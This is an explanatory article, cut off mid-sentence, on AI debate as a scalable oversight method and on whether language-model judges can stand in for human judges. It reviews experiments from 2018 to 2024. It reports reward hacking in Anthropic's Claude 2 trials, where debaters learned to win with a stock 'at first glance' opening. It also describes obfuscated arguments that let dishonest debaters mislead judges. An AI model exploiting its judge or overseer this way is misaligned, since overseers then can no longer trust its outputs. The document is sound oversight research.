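# Language-model judges in AI debate experiments and the question of human judgment

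## How AI debate works and why human judges were to be studied

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people responsible for them. Two systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge who knows less than they do reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Debate belongs to a family of methods called scalable oversight, which aim to let a weaker supervisor give accurate feedback to a stronger system.

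Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then working at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* to address a limit on what machines can learn from human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks for a machine to copy. Other tasks are too hard to demonstrate, but people can still recognise a good result. Few people could control a robot's joints to make it do a backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether it landed one. For still harder tasks, people cannot tell good work from bad even after seeing it, because the flaws are too subtle. A second AI system might point out the flaws, but its criticism could also be flawed, and so could a criticism of that criticism. Debate lets this exchange continue until the judge has heard enough to decide.

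### The game

Both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information as the winner. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each is trained to win as often as it can. The training would use self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did with the board game Go. After training, users can ask for the answer and skip the debate.

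In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to lie. In experiments, researchers usually assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, then see whether the debater with the right answer wins.

The standard illustration of AI debate is a choice of holiday. Irving and colleagues used it briefly in 2018, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gave a fuller version. A traveller asks an AI assistant where to go. One debater, Red, answers Alaska, and the other, Blue, answers Bali. The traveller leans towards Bali, but Red points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Blue replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Red has nothing to add, so Bali wins. In another possible debate, which Red also loses, Red objects that Bali is too hot, Blue replies that the traveller prefers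 too hot to too cold, Red says that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and Blue points out that it is January.

The possible objections and replies form a tree too large for a person to read, and a debate follows one path through it. That path can be informative if the debaters are good at predicting which lines of argument will win. A skilled Red would have chosen the most promising line for Alaska, so if that line fails, the traveller has some evidence that the others would have failed too. If the debaters are poor, the traveller can't infer this, because Red may have missed a better argument.

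Irving and Askell state the hope behind AI debate as a hypothesis: debate produces true and useful answers when both debaters play as well as possible, which means giving whatever argument a human finds most convincing. The 2018 paper says more bluntly that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Both claims are about the judge as much as the debaters, because which arguments are convincing depends on the judge.

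There is a mathematical argument for the hypothesis, and it shows where the uncertainty lies. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a procedure H that runs quickly and returns "true" or "false". Working alone, H can settle only the questions it can compute for itself, the class that computer scientists call P. If an adviser supplies a piece of evidence x for H to check, H can settle any question for which suitable evidence exists (the class NP). Now add an opponent who may answer with any reply y. The first debater wins only if

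∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if for question q there is some statement x that survives every possible reply y. Each further exchange adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. When the number of exchanges can grow with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can do this. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

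This proof assumes that the judge has limited computing power but never makes a mistake, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues acknowledged both assumptions. People do make mistakes, and a good debater could learn to exploit the many that are systematic.

### What the judge brings

Irving and Askell described two ways debate with a human judge might go. In the good case, the judge has biases but will correct for them once a debater points them out, or can check facts but does not know where to look. Honest debaters then help the judge reach conclusions the judge could not have reached alone. In the bad case, the judge enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed and resists evidence against it. The debater who flatters the prejudice then wins, and training produces more flattery.

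On this view, debate amplifies the judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. Irving and Askell inferred that it might work only for judges above some threshold of ability, and nobody knew whether people were above it. In a 2018 talk, Askell had called this the "positive amplification threshold", described it in terms of a person's rationality and goodness, and said it was speculative. The 2018 paper contains an earlier form of this worry, in a section on whether people will believe whatever they want to hear. Psychologists have documented belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. If a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, it may be very hard for the opponent to change the judge's mind.

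The threshold is an intuition, as Irving and Askell said in a footnote. The region between failure and success could be very wide. The threshold could also differ from question to question, in which case even strong judges would fall short on many questions, and there would be no single answer to whether people are good enough.

The one experiment in the 2018 paper illustrates both kinds of amplification on a small scale, though the judge was an image classifier and no language was involved. The debaters saw a handwritten digit, and the judge had to decide which of them had named it correctly after seeing only six of its pixels. When the six pixels were random, the classifier identified the digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 per cent of the images. The classifier's errors with random pixels were scattered over the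 digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that let debaters reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

Later theoretical work tries to replace "good enough" with a number. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly and that nobody knows which ones. It then lets the debater attacking a claim overwrite the human answers on up to that fraction of questions, so the defender can win only with an argument that survives any such set of errors. The post acknowledges that an error rate applies only to a particular set of questions. Trained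 debaters might steer towards strange questions that people rarely meet and often get wrong, in which case a low error rate on ordinary questions would offer little protection.

### Seven questions about human judges

Since the threshold could not be found by argument, Irving and Askell called for social scientists to run experiments. They took as their model Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, which had identified amateur "superforecasters" who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Some of that skill came from methods that other people could learn. Irving and Askell hoped researchers might find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way. They set out seven questions.

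1. How skilled are people as judges by default? Someone picked at random and given no training might fall for a convincing fallacy, and AI debaters would then learn to use it.
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones? They could compare a person's verdicts with those of other judges, of people with more time, or of experts. Ideally the filter would need no answer key, although researchers would need one to find out whether the filter works. Expertise in the subject may be a poor guide, as expert political forecasters sometimes do worse than non-experts.
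3. Does judging ability transfer across domains? It has to, if people are eventually to judge debates on questions where nobody has an independent way to check the answer.
4. Can training make people better judges? Candidates include practice, peer review, tournaments, exercises against known biases, and lessons in mapping out the structure of an argument.
5. What types of question do people answer well? Some biases may shrink when a question about probability is put in terms of frequencies. Where people remain unreliable, the AI system should learn to express uncertainty.
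6. Would restrictions on debate make it easier to judge? Calm, factual statements might help, though Irving and Askell allowed that it could turn out the other way around.
7. Can people judge better as a team? They might vote, or talk the case through first.

Condorcet's jury theorem describes when a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge. It assumes that judges vote independently and are equally likely to be right. Under those assumptions, voting improves accuracy if each judge is better than chance and reduces it if each is worse. For example, the majority vote of three judges is right about 65 per cent of the time if each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, but only about 35 per cent of the time if each is right 40 per cent of the time. Adding judges increases the gain or loss. Real judges who share a bias do not meet the assumption of independence.

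OpenAI said in *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), a notice published alongside the paper, that it planned to hire social scientists to work on this full time. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists open problems that it describes as inspired by Irving and Askell, including whether to weight judges by their confidence and whether discussion before a verdict helps. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, find that the cognitive and social properties of the human judgments used in AI training "remain strikingly under-examined."

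### An experiment with people in every role

In 2019, researchers could not study how people judge AI debates directly, because no AI system could debate. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write in ordinary language, were nowhere near sustaining an argument about a hard question. Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters instead. Two people would argue, a third would judge, and researchers would apply what they learned to machines once machines could take part. The proposal resembled the Wizard of Oz technique in human-computer interaction, in which a hidden person plays the part of the computer, except that the debaters would not be hidden. Irving and Askell kept the judge human because the judge was the part of the system they were unsure about.

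Each experiment would test whether, for a given task and judge, the winning strategy is honest. The experimenters must choose a task with a true answer they know and a false answer plausible enough that the judge cannot reject it at once. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must be able to check some facts, so a debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw would be hopeless. The full case for either answer should be too long to fit in the debate. The judge should not be able to spot the liar by a tone of voice or a suspicious pause, since an AI system would not reveal a lie that way.

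Informal trials showed how easily such an experiment goes wrong. In one game, the debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only the single pixel that each debater could reveal. The honest player usually won by pinning the liar down to smaller and smaller regions of the picture. But the judge could also spot the liar by asking each player to list details quickly for fifteen seconds. This works because people find it hard to invent details at speed, so researchers would learn nothing from it about AI debaters.

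In another trial, experts debated theoretical computer science before a layperson. The layperson misunderstood the question and sided with the dishonest expert, and the honest expert did not notice the misunderstanding. For the next debate, on quantum computing, the organisers let judges ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell did not treat either result as data, but the trials suggest that a judge's failure can come from the format as easily as from the judge.

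### Gaps and baselines

Researchers have given debaters an advantage over the judge in two main ways. With an information gap, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), for example, the debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge saw only in short quotations. With a capability gap, everyone has the same information but the debaters are the stronger reasoners. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the debaters and judge saw the same mathematics problem, but the judge was a weaker model.

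A gap in knowledge between debaters and judge is easier to arrange than a gap in reasoning ability, and Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 using the first as a substitute for the second. The substitute is imperfect because a judge who has not read a story can still understand any sentence quoted from it. Irving and colleagues also imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which the debaters narrow their dispute to one small inference that may still involve concepts the judge does not know. Hidden-text experiments provide little evidence about whether people can reliably check such a step.

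A judge's score after a debate also needs a baseline for comparison. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is right half the time, and the judge questions the adviser before deciding. In the holiday case, the traveller would have only one adviser, who would argue for Alaska or Bali depending on a coin flip. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its output. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training rewards a model for sounding right.

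The other baseline is the judge alone: the traveller picks between Alaska and Bali using only what they already know. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) called this the "naive judge" and added an "expert judge", who reads the hidden text and whose score is roughly the best one could hope for. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied a capability gap with no hidden text and instead recorded what each judge believed before the debate began.

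Debate may beat consultancy without adding anything to the judge's own knowledge, because a consultant who is wrong half the time can make a judge less accurate than they would have been unaided. Kenton and colleagues conceded that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. Beating an unaided judge is stronger evidence that debate helps, at least where the judge had some chance of knowing the answer.

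### Reservations, and the opposite substitution

Irving and Askell expected their experiments to be hard to interpret, and they worried mainly about finding that debate works when it does not. The aim is to learn how people judge when both debaters play well, so researchers would have to train the debaters before measuring the judges, and train them again whenever the task changed. Human debaters may also be bad at lying because they lack practice or dislike doing it, and experts may have spent their careers learning only to tell the truth about their subject. If the liars are clumsy, honest debaters win and the judges look better than they are. Even if the human liars are excellent, a future AI system might find a lie that no person thought of.

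For these reasons they trusted relative results more than absolute ones. If some form of debate led judges to the truth 90 per cent of the time on simple tasks with human debaters, that figure might well not hold for advanced AI. A finding that one format reliably beats another is more likely to hold. They also thought a negative result would be easier to believe than a positive one, because they expected the problem to get harder as the systems improved.

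Several teams ran human-judged debates over the next four years. By the end of that period, language models could argue, so people were no longer needed as debaters. Human judges remained slow and expensive, and Irving and Askell could not rule out needing tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions. To reduce the need for human judges, the 2018 paper had already suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. Irving and colleagues proposed checking this model by showing the same debates to it and to people, then measuring how closely their verdicts agreed.

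Many later studies used ready-made language models as judges instead. Kenton and colleagues described theirs as "stand-ins for human judges", chose them to save money and time, and left the comparison with people to future work. Such experiments use real AI debaters but replace the human judge. Irving and Askell had proposed the opposite, using stand-ins for the AI debaters, which machine learning would eventually supply, in order to study the judge.

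A ranking of debate formats found with language-model judges may not hold for human judges. Irving and Askell hoped that a ranking would hold when stronger debaters replaced weaker ones, but they gave no reason to expect the same when a different kind of judge replaces a person. Their threshold idea gives some reason to doubt it, because a format that helps a judge above the threshold could mislead one below it.

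## Debate experiments with human judges up to 2023, and the first model judges

The first judge in an AI debate experiment was an image classifier, used in a 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues planned to use people for every role in debates that needed language and machines for every role in debates that used only pictures. The classifier resembled a human judge only in having less information than the debaters.

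Irving and colleagues trained the classifier in advance to recognise digits from a few random inked pixels, then left it unchanged. They wrote that training it alongside the debaters would have made a particularly bad test, because that requires knowing the right answers, and debate is meant to work without them. The debaters needed no training. Before each pixel was chosen, a search program tried 10,000 ways the game might continue and used the classifier to score each outcome, which is more verdicts than a person could have given. This search let the debaters find most of the judge's weaknesses.

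With six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time when the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit, so that any wrong verdict counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater won only 74.4 per cent of the time. With four pixels, the rates were 85.2 per cent with the rule and 59.7 per cent without it. The judge was the same classifier in both formats, so the rule alone raised the honest debater's success rate by at least 14 points. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) mentions another early experiment with images, in which Kovařík used debate to train a classifier.

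### Physics debates at OpenAI

In 2019, a team at OpenAI began running debates with people as both debaters and judges. The questions were short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team first planned to collect verdicts from many online crowd workers but worried that the workers would rush. The debates were unreliable even when bright, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and shifted the meaning of ambiguous words. The team responded with stricter rules, including a form of cross-examination that held debaters to what they had said earlier.

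The new rules left one problem unsolved, which Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater can build a long argument whose conclusion both debaters know to be false, although neither can find the faulty step. In their simplified example, the liar argues that a huge number is prime by claiming that it has no prime factor below some threshold and none above it. A quick test shows the honest debater that the number is not prime, so one of the two claims must be false, but finding out which would require factorising the number. Honest debaters sometimes need long arguments too, and a liar can always reply that these must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge therefore sees much the same debate whichever side is honest, with one debater vouching for a long argument and the other insisting that it has a flaw they can't locate.

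As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a liar could do this with every physics question they had studied. A more careful judge would not solve the problem, because even the debaters do not know where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano suggested that safety might instead have to depend on trusting what models learn from their training data. They thought machine-learning experiments or theory would probably be more informative about this than experiments with people.

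### Two reading tests in which arguments did not help

Researchers at New York University (NYU) tested debate on reading comprehension instead of physics. Their questions came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a multiple-choice test on passages of about 5,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. People who had read the whole passage wrote and checked the questions, and readers with little time could answer only half of them. Most of the passages they used for debate were science-fiction stories, so a judge who hadn't read the story had little basis for choosing an answer. People scored 93.5 per cent on the test and the language models of the time scored 55.4 per cent, so people still had to write the arguments.

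Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reported the first experiment in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired 14 experienced writers, who each argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, in at most 500 characters and chose up to three quotations to support it. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer. The judges, 194 crowd workers, had 90 seconds with the passage to choose between two answers. They saw only the passage on some questions, the passage and quotations on others, and the passage, quotations and arguments on the rest.

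Quotations improved the judges' accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. In about half of the questions, the wrong option had tempted both hurried readers and people who had read the whole passage. On these, judges were right 68.0 per cent of the time with the passage alone, 73.3 per cent with quotations added and 71.7 per cent with arguments as well. Changing the time limit to 60 or 120 seconds in pilot trials made almost no difference. In a survey of 91 of the workers, nearly a quarter said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them, but this did not affect their accuracy. Parrish and colleagues thought the format might be to blame, because the two writers never rebutted each other's arguments.

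In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they tested that explanation with a second experiment that added a round of counter-arguments. They recruited 32 freelance judges, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment, with the option to abstain. The judges were right 74.8 per cent of the time without any arguments, 72.8 per cent after reading the opening arguments and 72.2 per cent after reading the counter-arguments too. When the researchers paid judges more to abstain if unsure, the judges gave fewer wrong answers, but the arguments still made no reliable difference.

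Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the result. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and at least 85 per cent of the sampled counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they opposed. They suspected that some questions were poorly suited to debate, such as those about a story's mood, where both answers were partly defensible.

In both experiments, judges could search the passage themselves, so the arguments could help only if they added something to what judges could find by skimming and made up for the time spent reading them. The set-up also differs from the one debate is meant for, in which the judge can't look up the answer.

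### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael and colleagues, also at NYU, removed the judge's access to the story. They recruited 19 people, who served as both debaters and judges: 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student experienced in Jewish legal reasoning. Judges could question the debaters after each round. They also stated how likely they thought each answer was and chose when to stop. Each judge's score was

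S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Confident mistakes are expensive under this rule. Giving the right answer a probability of 95 per cent costs 0.07 points, while giving it 5 per cent costs 4.3. A judge who declares the question a coin flip and stops at once scores −1.

The researchers collected 413 sessions, all with human judges. The debaters or consultants were people in some sessions and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, in others.

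| Who argued, and how | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

Judges were 84 per cent accurate in debates between people, ten percentage points higher than in consultancy. Debate between people was also the only condition in which the average judge scored better than someone who gave each answer a 50 per cent probability and stopped. The study had no separate group of unaided judges, but in 91 per cent of debates the judge started with a probability between 45 and 55 per cent for each answer, so the judges did much better than they could have by guessing.

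The comparison with consultancy is less certain. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but devised the consultancy condition only in June, so the mix of participants and their experience differed between conditions.

Debate gave no advantage when GPT-4 argued. This was the only condition in any of these studies with AI debaters and a human judge, the arrangement proposed in 2018. Michael and colleagues attributed the result mainly to GPT-4's weakness as a debater. It rarely engaged with its opponent's points, and 35 per cent of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3 per cent for people.

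When arguing for the wrong answer, GPT-4 consultants deceived the judge only 13 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for human consultants. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87 per cent) than for the right one (74 per cent), perhaps because its false arguments were clumsy enough to recognise. Consultancy therefore looked safer with GPT-4 than it would with a more skilled deceiver. The researchers concluded that as debaters become more skilled, debate improves and consultancy gets worse. But they based this on comparing people with GPT-4, which differ in many ways besides skill.

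They also recorded why judges got human debates wrong, often finding more than one cause per debate. In 46 per cent of these debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38 per cent, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In 33 per cent, the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or straight after a change of mind, which left the debaters no chance to respond. Judges were overconfident when they were at least 95 per cent sure, as they were right 88 per cent of the time in those cases.

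Some judges were much better than others. The best two got all 36 of their human debates right, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90 per cent of the time. Irving and Askell had hoped that researchers could find good judges in advance, but this ranking was made afterwards from few debates per person, so some of the difference between judges may be luck.

Michael and colleagues gave three reasons why debate helped their judges and not those of Parrish and colleagues. Their debates continued until the judge was satisfied, the judge could ask questions, and the judge couldn't read the story. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) repeats these reasons. They are plausible, but Michael and colleagues changed all three features at once and also used different judges, most of them practised debaters who learned the right answer after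 every session. Their study therefore can't show which change mattered. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with a judge reading alone, while Michael and colleagues compared it with consultancy, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

### A model judge at Anthropic

In late 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan of the AI company Anthropic published *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a report on debates in which the debaters and the judge were all versions of Claude 2, Anthropic's language model at the time. The debates used QuALITY questions with two possible answers, and only the debaters could read the passage.

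Earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed because models didn't engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore had each debater write one long opening statement without seeing the other's, as in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues. A program checked each quotation against the passage and marked those it could not verify, and the judge was told not to trust the marked quotations.

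Radhakrishnan trained the debaters by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output. The model wrote an argument for each answer, and an argument's reward was higher the further the judge leaned towards its side. At the same time, Radhakrishnan trained the judge to predict the right answer from the question and the two arguments. Training used 1,586 questions, and testing used another 500.

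On the test questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 per cent before training to 74.7 per cent after 25 training steps and 77.7 per cent after 50. Radhakrishnan also tested a "blind" judge, which saw the question and answers but no arguments. It scored about 67 per cent both before and after training on the same questions, so the benefit of reading the arguments grew from about 6 points to nearly 11. These figures average over debaters of different strengths, so the improvement came from the judge getting better at reading debates.

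The debaters' Elo ratings also rose with training, and rose further when the researchers generated several arguments and submitted the one the judge rated highest. Radhakrishnan had hoped that stronger debaters would make the judge more accurate but found no strong effect. When one debater was much stronger than the other, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which of them was arguing for the right answer, although the fully trained judge was harder to mislead in this way.

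In early trials, an untrained model judge supplied the reward, and the debaters learned to exploit it. When arguing for the wrong answer, they were more likely to win if they began by admitting that the right one might look correct "at first glance", so they started doing this every time. This is reward hacking, since the phrase won debates without making the arguments any better. Training the judge alongside the debaters stopped it, but Radhakrishnan warned that similar problems could return. The phrase worked on this version of Claude 2 but might not have worked on people.

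Unlike Michael and colleagues' human judges, who started close to 50–50, the blind Claude 2 judge picked the right answer two times in three without reading any arguments. The comparison is rough because the questions were different. The wording of the answers may have given some of them away, or some of the stories may have been in Claude 2's training data. Michael and colleagues had warned about the second possibility, because many QuALITY stories are free to read online. A judge that can recall the story doesn't need the debate, so its accuracy is weak evidence about whether debate works.

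Radhakrishnan's stated aim was to find out whether models at Claude 2's level could be used for debate research at all. A model judge suited that aim because the training needed a judge to supply rewards. He did not argue that Claude 2 judged as a person would. He described the judge in debate as "either another AI system or a human", or a combination of the two, and listed experiments with human judges among the next steps.

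Radhakrishnan's judge also differed from the model judge proposed in 2018 in how it was trained. It learned from the correct answers, whereas the 2018 judge was to learn from human verdicts and so would copy human judgment, including its faults. Irving and colleagues had advised against training the judge on correct answers when testing debate. Radhakrishnan partly met their objection by using separate test questions, whose answers the judge had not seen. But these came from the same reading test as the training questions, and in real use there may be no answer key for anything similar. He proposed a stricter test, in which the judge would stop learning before the debaters moved on to a new kind of task.

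### The case for using models as judges

Samuel Bowman, who worked at both NYU and Anthropic and had co-written all three NYU debate studies, made the plainest argument for model judges in a workshop talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023). He called language models likely "a good proxy for humans during training". The claim covers only training, and Bowman still described the overall plan as human-moderated debate, with human supervision as the source of trust. He also asked whether human judging has important blind spots that training can't remove, a question a model judge could help answer only if it had the same blind spots.

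There were also practical reasons to use model judges. Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to get from their first pilots to final results, for 413 sessions. Each participant could judge only one question per story, because they would remember the story in a second debate. A model can judge the same story repeatedly and keep no memory of it between debates. Reinforcement learning also needs a verdict on every practice debate, and collecting these from people would have been very slow. The human studies had not settled whether debate helps. Two had found no benefit from arguments, and the third had found one only when the arguments came from people.

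Michael and colleagues had planned a more gradual move from human to model judges. Skilled human judges would decide debates on many subjects, researchers would train a model judge on their verdicts, and people would keep checking that model as the debaters improved. They said researchers might instead train the model on correct answers, or on both, but thought human verdicts might make it rely more on the debate and less on its prior knowledge.

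One way to test Bowman's claim about training is to give people and models the same debates, as Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had people and language models judge the same kind of debate.

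## The 2024 study in which people and models judged the same kind of debate

Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories the judge could not read, and had both people and models judge the debates. The trials took place between November 2023 and January 2024, and the work won a best paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The scores are still useful for comparing human and model judges on the same questions, although newer systems have long since overtaken every model in the study.

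### The stories, the debaters and the judges

The questions came from QuALITY, the reading test the New York University researchers had used, and concerned science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and most hurried readers had got wrong. They cut the four answer options to the right one and the wrong one that readers had found most tempting.

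Each debate had three rounds. The debaters wrote at the same time, with at most 150 words each per round, and saw only what both had written in earlier rounds. They were instructed to open with a case that someone who hadn't read the story could follow, then to attack the opponent's argument, and then to answer the opponent's attack. A consultant had 300 words per round, so the judge read at most 900 words from the advisers in either protocol. Any advantage of debate therefore couldn't be explained by two debaters writing more than one consultant.

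As in Radhakrishnan's debates, a program checked every quotation against the story. Human judges saw exact matches in green and all other quotations in yellow. The program could confirm that the quoted words were in the story, but not who spoke them or what they meant in context.

The main debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. They used best-of-16 sampling to choose each argument. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts, and another copy, which had not seen the story, read each one beside a dummy reply in which the opponent only insisted on being right. That copy estimated how likely it was to side with the draft, and the draft with the highest estimate went into the debate. This method requires no answer key, and both debaters used it whether their answer was right or wrong.

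Khan and colleagues recruited 30 fluent English speakers as judges through an annotation company, at 35 dollars an hour. The recruits practised for a week on 24 easier questions about magazine articles and saw the right answer after each one. They then spent a week on 24 hard questions without seeing the right answers. The researchers dropped the quarter of the group who agreed least with the others, along with anyone who wrote poor explanations, which left 21 judges.

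The researchers did not use accuracy in that selection. When they checked it afterwards, ranking the recruits by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by agreement. This is an early answer to one of Irving and Askell's seven questions, whether researchers can identify good judges without an answer key. But the method depends on most recruits being right. If most shared a bias, selecting for agreement would favour the judges who had it.

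In the final test, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions over four weeks. In some debates, called static, the judge read a finished transcript, and in others the judge could question the debaters between rounds. Consultancy had the same two versions, but in the static one GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant and the human judge only read the exchange. The human judges no longer learned whether their verdicts were correct.

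GPT-4-Turbo was also the main model judge. Its verdict sometimes depended on which answer was listed first, so it judged each debate twice, with the order of the answers swapped.

### The same ranking with different gaps

| Judge | Alone | With a consultant | With a debate | Gain from consultancy | Further gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 18 points | 10 points |
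| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 6 points | 22 points |

People and GPT-4-Turbo both judged most accurately with a debate, less accurately with a consultant and least accurately alone. Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points over judging alone for both. A researcher who had tested only GPT-4-Turbo would therefore have ranked the protocols correctly for people too.

The same researcher would have underestimated consultancy. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, a single adviser appeared almost useless, and debate beat consultancy by 22 points. Human judges learned a good deal from a single adviser, so debate's lead was less than half as large.

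Half of the consultants argued for the wrong answer, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50 per cent. If r is the share of right consultants a judge believes and w the share of wrong ones, then

accuracy = (r + 1 − w) / 2.

With 54 per cent accuracy, GPT-4-Turbo chose the consultant's answer only 8 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. For people, the difference was 56 points.

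People seem to have been better than the models at noticing when a consultant's evidence did not support the conclusion. Their advantage did not come from asking better questions. In static consultancy they asked none and read an exchange that GPT-4-Turbo had conducted, yet Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between their results in the static and interactive versions.

The 18-point gain is less certain than the 10-point one because the human judge-alone score came from a separate experiment, with 24 different questions and 480 judgments. If a few of those questions were unusually easy or hard to guess, the baseline could be several points off. The comparison of debate with consultancy used the same 47 questions for both, so it does not have this problem. The difference between them was statistically significant in the static version (p = 0.001) and narrowly so in the interactive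 one (p = 0.048).

GPT-4-Turbo scored 48 per cent when judging alone, no better than a coin flip, so it probably did not remember the stories or guess the answers from their wording. Radhakrishnan's Claude 2 judge had done much better than chance unaided, so the later study is a cleaner test of what a model judge learns from a debate.

Static debate worked as well for people as interactive debate. Michael and colleagues had credited three features for their positive result. The static debates kept only one of these, the hidden story, and people still scored far above their unaided level. Hiding the story therefore looks like the most important of the three, although the debaters and judges also differed between the studies.

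Michael and colleagues had found no advantage for debate when GPT-4 argued. Khan and colleagues found one in every experiment that compared the two protocols, including an early trial in which GPT-4 debated without best-of-16 sampling, so selecting persuasive drafts can't be the whole explanation for the different results. Another likely cause is the instructions, which told the debaters what to do in each round and asked them to address the opponent's points. GPT-4 had rarely addressed its opponent's points in the earlier study.

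### How much of the gap a debate closes

A raw gain in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how much improvement was possible. Khan and colleagues used a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR), which compares the gain with the distance between a judge alone and a judge who can read the story:

PGR = (accuracy with the protocol − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy alone).

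GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5 per cent when it could read the story and 48 per cent when it could not, a gap of 44.5 points. Debate raised its score without the story to 75.6 per cent, recovering 27.6 points, or 62 per cent of the gap. Consultancy recovered 6 points, about 13 per cent of the gap. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate recovered around 60 per cent.

A similar calculation for people is rougher because the human judges never took the test with the stories in front of them. Readers in the original QuALITY study scored 89 per cent on its hard questions. Khan and colleagues regarded this as a minimum, since they had kept only questions that all the unhurried readers got right. With 89 per cent as the upper limit, debate closed 97 per cent of the gap for people and consultancy closed 62 per cent. With 100 per cent as the limit, debate closed 70 per cent and consultancy 45 per cent.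 On either assumption, consultancy closed far more of the gap for people than for GPT-4-Turbo.

Among the model judges tested on the 400 questions, stronger ones recovered more of the gap with debate and less of it with consultancy. People were better than every model judge with debate, so from this trend one would expect them to gain less from consultancy than the models did, but they gained much more.

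### Measuring persuasiveness

Debate is meant for questions where nobody has the correct answers, so its designers need a way to improve debaters without them. Khan and colleagues used persuasiveness, which is how often a judge sides with a debater. Dan Valentine, who ran the paper's human experiments, said in an online discussion of it that "more persuasive" meant only a higher win rate in debate. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping answers the second time.

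To compare many debaters, the researchers converted win rates into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of their debates equal to
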